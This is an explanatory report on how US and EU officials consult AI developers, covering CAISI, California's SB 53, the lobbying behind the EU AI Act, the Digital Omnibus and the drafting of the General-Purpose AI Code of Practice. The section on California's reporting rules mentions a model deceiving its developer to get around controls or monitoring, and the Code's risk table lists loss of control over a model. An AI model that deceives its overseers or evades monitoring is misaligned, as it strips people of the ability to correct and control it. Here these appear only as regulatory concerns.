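# How US and EU policymakers consult AI developers on governance

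## Who is consulted, by whom and why

Officials in the European Union, the US federal government and the American states ask AI developers, the companies that build AI models and make them available, for test results, opinions on draft rules and sometimes promises. Consultation here means any organised exchange, public or private, in which officials seek information, views or commitments from companies while drafting rules or monitoring compliance. Examples include a letter answering a government notice and a form that a company must file with a regulator within two weeks.

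Most of these exchanges concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and especially the most capable ones, which American officials call frontier models. Few companies build frontier models. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the US Commerce Department had agreements to test the models of five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

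### Why officials ask

AI developers have information and access that officials need. Before release, a developer is often the only party with access to a model, and it holds the results of its own tests, including records of what went wrong. University researchers can probe a model only after its release. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of public comments on US policy, adds that capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects, and that no single body can form an expert consensus. Regulators therefore rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce.

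California's lawmakers wrote a version of this reasoning into law in the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They noted that companies study the effects of their technology internally and that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. But they found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, and concluded that the state needed mandatory, standardised reports.

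Compliance also depends on the companies. If a rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous skills, the developer's own engineers will usually run the test, and they know which tests are feasible and which ones a model can pass without being safe. Officials who don't consult them may write a requirement that is either impossible or effortless to meet.

### The danger of capture

Policymakers' dependence on companies for expertise also gives those companies a chance to influence the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and notes that the dominant technology companies supplying the expertise "are not disinterested". An engineer who tells an official that a test is impractical may be right, but may also work for a company that doesn't want to pay for it, and the official often has no independent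 way to check the claim.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence makes policy serve the industry at the public's expense. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition covers any effect that special interests have on any kind of government intervention. Under that definition, a comment letter that corrected an arithmetic error in a draft rule would count as capture. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, comes closer to the narrower meaning, describing regulation that turns away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. The narrower meaning is the useful one here because companies influence nearly every rule they are consulted on, and much of that influence does no harm.

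Capture can occur without corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. An honest official who spends a year talking mainly to company engineers may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Tran and colleagues discuss a related mechanism that the scholar Wagner named "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the sheer volume of technical material they submit.

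Capture is also hard to prove. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences is not proof of capture. A company may have asked for something sensible, or officials may have reached the same view on their own. Someone alleging capture has to show that the industry's influence produced the rule and that the rule harmed the public.

### The institutions

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt them. One such law, the AI Act of 2024, binds every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market. The Act calls these companies "providers", and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

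The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, in consultation with a Scientific Panel of independent experts, as the consultancy EY (2025) explains.

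Companies must show that they comply with the AI Act, but they can choose how. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presents the July 2025 Code as a voluntary tool for doing so. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act. The White House sets policy through executive orders and negotiates with companies directly. CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. By late 2026 its name had changed again. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and says its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House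 office. A month earlier, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) says the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

An administration can rearrange CAISI in this way partly because Congress has not set its structure in law. Roll Call reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill that would do this (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress could also create binding duties for developers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with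 power to block dangerous models. None had become law. Several state legislatures, including California's, have passed binding laws of their own.

Federal arrangements for frontier models have thus been largely voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" with developers and specifies that its provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

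This may not be fully voluntary in practice. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. In a passing newsletter comment, Hashim and colleagues say that a Senate bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Their comment fits the position of companies that want the administration's goodwill on other matters.

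### Drafting and monitoring

Officials consult companies while drafting a rule to learn what is feasible, what it would cost and where the wording is wrong. Once the rule is in force, they consult companies again to get facts about a particular model.

US federal agencies usually draft regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and must consider them before issuing the final version. The worry at this stage is that companies will shape the rule in their favor. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is part of monitoring, where a company has little chance to change the rule. The worry there is that the company will leave something out, or that officials will lack the skill to notice what matters in the report.

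In practice the stages overlap. Companies that signed the EU's Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently, and discussing how to apply a text often involves deciding what it means. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change definitions such as "frontier model", taking account of input from industry and others. A developer that reports under the current definition can therefore argue for a different one.

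### Four questions to ask of any channel

Consultation channels differ in who is admitted, whether the exchange is public, whether participation is compulsory, and whether officials must respond to what they hear.

A consultation that is formally open to everyone can still be narrow in practice. Anyone may respond when a US agency publishes a call for written comments. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings related to AI and set aside 10,452 as too short to be likely to have substance. Individuals wrote about four fifths of the short comments. A company with policy staff, by contrast, sends a long document with footnotes. Some meetings are by invitation only, such as the one where the heads of a few firms signed the White House accord.

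When consultation is public, outsiders can check what a company told the government and whether the government gave way. Most federal agencies must post the comments they receive, although Tran and colleagues still had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 of them. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There can be good reasons for secrecy. California exempts incident reports from its public records law because details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, though this means outsiders have to trust the officials who read the reports.

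When participation is voluntary, a company decides what to share and can stop. A legal duty removes that choice, at least for what the law lists, and how much pressure it puts on the company depends on the penalty. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a "large frontier developer", a category that starts at $500 million in yearly revenue. A single fine would therefore be no more than about 0.2% of the company's yearly revenue.

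Agencies that are obliged to answer comments often do so without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. The obligation still helps people who have no other way to reach the official. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it may, and need not, review those from the public.

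### A dangerous capability, found before release

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so both the European and Californian rules apply. Six weeks before the planned release in both markets, its testers discover that the model can break into the control systems of power stations without human guidance. No one outside the company has used the model, and it has caused no harm.

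**Brussels.** The company should already have told the AI Office that the model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that providers can know beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. This is the reason for the early deadline.

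But the size of the training run triggers this notice, regardless of what the company discovered about power stations. Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (European Union, 2024). A worrying test result that has caused no harm is hard to call an incident. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it has promised the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release, and it can tell the office sooner.

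Cancelling the release would make a company's obligations less clear. The Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company that kept the model in its laboratory could argue that it had no further obligations to the EU.

The US executive order does not require the company to tell anyone what its testers found. The company may ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. A company with a CAISI agreement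 can also have CAISI evaluate the model. The order's framework would have been a poor fit if the testers had instead found that the model was good at designing pathogens, because the framework's tests measure cyber capabilities.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline applies to the discovery, because the statute's definition requires actual harm, with one exception. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the engineers had caught the model doing that, the company would have had to report it even though nobody was hurt.

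Two other duties do apply. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. When it releases the model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it may redact to protect trade secrets or security. The state could therefore learn of the capability weeks after the testers did, or on the day of release.

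The government could also learn from one of the company's testers. An employee responsible for assessing catastrophic risks may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk. The company may not retaliate.

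## How companies are heard when EU law is written

Companies could give their views at every step between 2018, when the European Commission set up its first expert group on AI, and 2024, when the AI Act reached its final text. There is a public record of who took part in the early steps. But negotiators settled the most disputed wording in closed meetings in 2023, and much of what outsiders know about the companies' part in those talks comes from leaks and freedom-of-information requests. In 2025 the Commission reopened the Act, using a kind of fast procedure that the EU's Ombudsman has criticised.

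### The expert group of 2018 and 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was responsible for writing ethics guidelines and recommending policies and investments. The European Commission planned for up to 30 members in its call for applicants but appointed 52. Under the terms of the call, the group's work would not bind the Commission. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW and Zalando among the companies with a seat.

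The group's membership changed over time. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022), a reply to a parliamentary question, puts the final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry thus had nearly four times as many seats as civil society. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, answered that the group's task went well beyond ethics, and that representing business properly required companies of different sizes and sectors. Experts who applied in a personal capacity had to declare their interests, and the Commission checked the declarations.

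Counting seats may understate industry's presence. The investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* found that many of the experts who advised the EU, including academics, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. These ties make the division between the 23 and the 17 less clear, though they don't show that anyone changed their advice.

The advice was not binding, but according to the European Commission, the seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the group's guidelines shaped the legislation that followed. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies, began its response to the draft Act by recalling its part in the group. The employers' federation BusinessEurope, in its paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, asked lawmakers to replace the Commission's definition of AI with the expert group's. Industry representatives had helped write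 the group's text, which trade associations could then recommend as the view of independent experts.

### The White Paper consultation of 2020

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document setting out options for a future law, and opened an online questionnaire to citizens and organisations until mid-June. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 responses, 84% of them from EU member states, and more than 400 position papers. Among the 505 organisations that gave their identity and an EU location, 201 were companies or business associations, 109 were NGOs or consumer groups and 85 were academic. Only 52 of the 201 businesses worked in technology, so most of the businesses consulted were firms that might use AI.

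The groups disagreed about whether Europe needed a new law. Overall, 42% of respondents thought it did. The share was 56% among citizens, 46% among civil society organisations, 41% among small and medium-sized companies, and 11% among large companies. The Commission still proposed a new law in April 2021.

Large companies did better on the law's scope. Of those that responded, 63% wanted compulsory requirements only for high-risk uses of AI, compared with 39% of citizens, and the proposal placed most of its duties on those uses. The White Paper had suggested this limit before the companies responded, so the proposal's agreement with them does not show that they influenced it. Industry also preferred to assess its own compliance. The proposal let most providers of high-risk systems do so, although 62% of all respondents had supported combining checks before and after a product reaches the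 market.

Citizens had less success on facial recognition and other ways of identifying people at a distance. More than half (55%) wanted a ban in public places, compared with 4% of businesses, but the Commission proposed to ban only live identification by police, with exceptions.

### Feedback on the 2021 proposal

The Commission then invited comments on the draft itself. Tech Monitor counted 304 submissions, which it said was far more than other technology bills had attracted, but it didn't divide the respondents by type. The questions were more specific by this stage. TechUK, a British trade body, complained that the definition of AI would catch statistical software and ordinary computer programs. IBM and Huawei also asked for a narrower definition.

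The final Act does define AI more narrowly. The 2021 draft listed techniques, including statistical methods, while the text in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce an output. But lawyers and academics had also criticized the list, arguing that it would soon be out of date, so lawmakers had good reason to change it whether or not IBM had written to them.

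Small firms had a different complaint about the draft, which left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. In these bodies, committees of companies and other experts work out how a product can meet a legal requirement. Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance told Tech Monitor that small firms rarely have time to sit on those committees, so large companies would probably shape the standards. She suggested paying small firms to attend.

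### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations, and it became the part of the Act that mattered most to AI developers.

OpenAI was lobbying EU officials on the AI Act before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained Commission records through freedom-of-information requests. They show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and raised concerns that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees had not explained "what good regulation should look like". In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which the company says policymakers had requested.

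The dispute was about who would have the legal duties. A language model can write a poem or help to screen job applicants. If the law treats the model itself as high-risk, its developer must meet the requirements on traceability, transparency and human oversight, whereas if the law classifies only the use, those duties fall on whoever builds the hiring tool. OpenAI took the second view. It wrote in its paper, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. Google and OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, had already made much the same argument.

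In the paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It asked to be allowed to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a new assessment, and for exemptions for modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or exam questions that a person would then check.

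To support its position, OpenAI described its own safeguards at length. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now found it inconsistent that the company boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI could reply that a safeguard suited to one product can make a poor rule for a whole industry. That argument would have been more persuasive if the company had said which of its safeguards it would accept as law.

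In June 2023, Parliament adopted its opening position for talks with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text. It dropped the wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, left out the amendment on human-seeming content and included an exemption that Leufer thought "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

### The closed negotiations of 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reconcile their versions of a law in closed meetings known as trilogues. There is no call for comments, so companies have to reach the negotiators directly or work through a national government. Some tried public pressure first. Soon after Parliament's vote, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for lighter rules.

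In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. They wanted to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Developers would face no penalties at first, though governments could add them later if companies broke the codes.

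France and Germany each had a company with much to gain. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, were among Europe's few developers of large language models, and both argued for regulating applications rather than the underlying models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared such models to programming languages, whose makers can't foresee every use. He thought strict rules for applications would improve the models anyway, because firms that had to comply would buy only from developers who helped them comply. Mistral also had unusually good access to the French state. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022.

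The weak point in Mensch's argument is that a small firm building a hiring tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and may have only a few suppliers to choose from. Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules for models, and the dispute threatened the whole Act for some weeks. The institutions reached a deal in December.

| Who asked, and when | The request | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
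|---|---|---|
| Most large companies, 2020 | Compulsory rules for high-risk uses only | Most duties apply to high-risk uses, but there are also bans, labelling rules and a chapter on general-purpose models |
| BusinessEurope, IBM, Huawei and TechUK, 2021 | A narrower definition of AI | A narrower definition |
| OpenAI, 2022 | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | No such label, but separate duties for the models, with heavier ones for the most capable |
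| OpenAI, 2022 | Exemptions for tools that only assist people | An exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions, unless they profile people |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Codes of conduct for models, with no penalties at first | Binding duties and fines, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |

OpenAI has the best documented case for influence, because the text moved towards its requests after it made them. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for Perrigo. But the records don't show a drafter adopting OpenAI's language or reasoning, and Google and Microsoft were pressing the same point, so nobody can say what OpenAI's seven pages added. The release of ChatGPT two months after the paper arrived also changed the debate. Lawmakers had been arguing about whether to put such systems in the high-risk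 class, and now they had grounds to create a separate class, which OpenAI says it supported.

The three governments lost on the main question, because the duties on developers are binding, but other provisions came closer to what they wanted. The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, openly released models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose such a risk, and fines for model providers started a year after the duties did. The open-release exemption suited Mistral, whose models were then free for anyone to download. But negotiators were already discussing a tiered system in October, before the joint paper, and France had its own industrial reasons for protecting a national AI company. The public record doesn't show how much of the outcome came from Mistral's influence and how much from the French government's own preferences.

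### Reopening the Act: the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. On 19 November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules applied, the Commission proposed to amend it. The proposal was part of a wider digital "omnibus", the EU's term for a package that changes several laws at once, usually to cut paperwork.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) describes how officials consulted:

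- Three public consultations in the spring of 2025, on AI strategy, cybersecurity and data, included questions about simplifying the rules. Together they drew 718 responses.
- A call for evidence on the digital package as a whole ran from 16 September to 14 October and drew 513.
- A panel for small and medium-sized companies drew 106 written responses.
- Officials held a "reality check", at which participants described their experience of applying the Act, and "a large number" of bilateral meetings.

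These totals overstate how thorough the exercise was. The 718 responses came from consultations on three subjects, only one of which was AI. The call for evidence, which was the chance to comment on the whole package, closed 36 days before the Commission published its proposal, leaving little time for a submission to change much. The Commission gave no number for the bilateral meetings and did not say in the proposal who attended them.

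The Commission also skipped the impact assessment, which normally compares a proposal's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. It said the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. A staff paper set out the reasoning, the views of those consulted and the expected savings, which the Commission put at €297 million to €433 million. That explanation is plausible for changes to forms and registration, but much weaker for the delay to the high-risk rules. Lawmakers could have chosen a different delay or none, and people subject to AI in hiring or policing would wait longer for protection.

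In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) proposed more flexible monitoring of products already on the market, an end to authorities' access to source code, and an industry advisory council. It also proposed replacing the Act's separate assessments of the effects on fundamental rights with data-protection assessments.

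The Commission proposed to drop the standard monitoring plan, which was the first of DIGITALEUROPE's requests. The other three aren't among the main measures it listed, and for the fundamental rights assessments it promised guidelines and a template. On the delay the companies wanted, it proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards or other support, because the standards were late. Here again, officials could see for themselves the problem behind the companies' request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

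Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The new regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Those rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delays are 16 and 12 months, which are two thirds and half of the pause the companies had requested. The regulation did not pause the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

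The regulation eased some requirements but also banned further AI practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Machinery makers got more than a delay. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act no longer applies directly to their products, and that the Commission may add safety requirements for AI under the separate machinery law. In its proposal, the Commission had promised only guidelines on how the two laws fit together, so the exemption seems to have emerged during negotiations between Parliament and the Council, after the public consultations had closed.

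Critics disagree about whether companies gained much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, Brussels mainly gained time for itself. A company planning its next product might still value that time, even if its eventual duties are the same.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the Commission's reply

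The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions and can recommend changes but can't order them. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho issued a recommendation on three earlier sets of proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, on companies' sustainability duties, farm subsidies and migration. The European Ombudsman (2025) found that the Commission had no procedure to ensure that it prepared urgent laws in a transparent, inclusive and evidence-based way.

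The inquiry didn't cover the Digital Omnibus, so it made no finding against the AI proposal. The Commission had also defended that proposal differently, as technical more than urgent, and had held a public call for evidence. The complaints do overlap on the missing impact assessment and on the use of reality checks and "implementation dialogues", in which commissioners discuss existing laws with businesses and others. The dialogues are now routine. In 2025 the Commission reported holding 28 of them, across all policy areas, with more than 550 participants.

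The European Commission (2026) replied on 18 February, promising to publish a climate assessment with every legislative proposal. It has also been revising its Better Regulation Guidelines, the internal rules on evidence and consultation. ClientEarth, one of the groups that had complained, says in *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026) that the Commission admitted failures of transparency but refused to fix the way it makes laws.

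Ombudsman Anjinho was milder when closing the inquiry on 23 June, calling the reply "overall constructive" but too general (European Ombudsman, 2026). According to ClientEarth, the decision also found that dialogues and reality checks give big lobbies disproportionate weight compared with civil society. The Council adopted the Digital Omnibus six days after the decision.

### The position in December 2026

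Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The bans added by the Omnibus took effect on 2 December.

One of the standards for high-risk systems came out in October 2026, and committees are still drafting the rest. As of that month, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice instead, but a company is presumed to comply with the law only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally published for that purpose.

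## How the EU's code of practice was drafted with the companies

Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 400 organisations took part, and the developers among them also had a series of separate meetings with the experts.

### Why the Act left the detail to a code

The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires testing and protection against cyberattack. These articles don't specify how much testing is enough, or whether racial bias in a model's answers counts as a systemic risk.

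Lawmakers had a reason to keep the rules vague. According to Soder and Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a specific rule for a fast-changing technology may be obsolete before it applies, though companies may not know how to comply with a vague one. The AI Act relies heavily on standards bodies to fill in the details, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But a standard can take years to write, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025.

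Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes of practice. The office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part, and civil society, other companies, academics and independent experts may support the process. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first code. If no adequate code existed by the time the providers' duties took effect, the Commission could write common rules instead.

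Companies that blocked a code might face rules they had not helped to write. The Commission needed the big developers to sign, because a voluntary code that they ignored would achieve little. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society participant told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory in early 2025.

### The call for participants and the thirteen drafters

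The European AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* was open to developers, companies that use their models, other industry bodies, civil society, rightsholders and academics. An organisation had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, which lists lobbyists, and a developer had to show that it operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps to do so.

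Everyone admitted joined a plenary that met only online. It had four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked:

- Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright.
- Working Group 2 covered how to identify and assess systemic risks.
- Working Group 3 covered technical ways to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity.
- Working Group 4 covered how companies should manage risk internally, including how they report incidents.

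Members could comment on each draft during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The groups' chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. Among the chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office gave the chairs and vice-chairs legal advice and organisational support, and consultants handled logistics.

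The plenary first met on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 people attending. European Commission pages from the following months repeated that figure, including *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from March 2025. The Commission later counted over 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops across the whole process. The later participant count is higher because it covers a year, during which more people presumably joined.

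### From the first workshop to the final text

The chairs met the developers before publishing any text. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced a meeting on 23 October at which the chairs would ask guiding questions, some based on the companies' responses to an earlier consultation. Participants would speak under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to the whole plenary.

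The first draft followed on 14 November. It drew on that workshop and on the consultation, which had received 427 submissions from all kinds of participants. The working groups met the next week. The chairs received 354 written comments and presented their work to the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, and to members of the European Parliament.

The chairs published a second draft on 19 December, only five weeks after the first. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they admitted that the work was rushed, warning that suggestions they had adopted might later be dropped and that they might not yet have reached passages left unchanged. Participants had until 15 January to reply, over Christmas and the New Year. They sent 336 submissions, and the developers had another workshop the following week.

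The chairs had planned to publish a third draft in mid-February but published it on 11 March. Comments closed on 30 March, a few days after the fourth round of provider workshops. If the Commission's total counts the same kind of submission throughout, this last round of comments drew roughly 480 submissions, more than any earlier round.

The chairs then worked in private for over three months. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process. The US government had also written to the Commission to object to the Code. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

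Some of the wording changed in those months without another open round of comments. The March draft, for example, contained a commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. According to Soder and Prović, the final text only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower law, which they think probably wouldn't protect a developer's employees in the United States. The chairs who wrote the safety chapter seem to have regretted the gap. In a statement published with the Code, they called current whistleblower protections limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

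### What only developers could do

Developers had the same rights in the plenary as everyone else, and could also attend the provider workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that 15 US companies were invited to the workshops, nearly half the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. France's Mistral and Finland's Silo AI also took part.

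In a workshop, a company could explain to a chair why it thought a test was impractical, then hear and answer the chair's doubts. The working group meetings allowed much less back-and-forth. According to the investigation, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool called Slido and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis, but they had no chat and couldn't unmute themselves. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they received the document under discussion.

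The European Commission described the same meetings more favourably. Its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) mentioned spoken feedback, questions to the chairs and interactive polls. The two accounts are compatible, because in an online meeting with hundreds of people a few can speak while the rest answer polls.

The workshops also let companies make arguments that no one outside the room could rebut. Minutes would have helped, and the AI Office promised them in July, October and December 2024. But Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants did not receive them. If so, a university researcher who knew that a disputed test was feasible had no way of finding out that a developer had told the chairs it was not.

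When *Coded for Privileged Access* appeared in April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to accept, because the AI Office's own call had offered developers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

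A better defence of the workshops would have been that the Code is for developers, who know which tests their engineers can run and whose signatures it would need. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act didn't require. This justifies holding the workshops, but it doesn't explain why the other participants should not have received the minutes.

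Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. This was true by headcount, since about 350 organisations were outside the provider workshops. But the plenary didn't vote on the text, so being outnumbered did the developers little harm. Google and Microsoft also sent position papers to national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board and would later have to judge whether the Code was adequate.

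### The list of systemic risks

Successive drafts of the code show how the dispute over which risks companies must assess developed. Developers have to test for each risk on the fixed list, set limits and explain their decisions to the AI Office, but they may not have to do any of this for other risks.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
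| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control over a model | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| AI systems that automate AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
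| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, where illegal | Off the list; assessed only under certain conditions | Off the list, but companies must consider it |
| Harm to privacy or the environment | Off the list, which was open-ended | Off the list, but companies must consider it | Off the list; assessed only under certain conditions | Off the list, but companies must consider it |

The November list had six entries, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. A second law firm's summary, RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, adds that the list was not exhaustive. In December the chairs merged two entries, leaving five, and named a second group of risks that companies had to consider but would not automatically have to assess. They kept discrimination on the main list because, they reasoned, a biased model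 used for important automated decisions could harm large numbers of people, and its bias could spread to the many products built on it.

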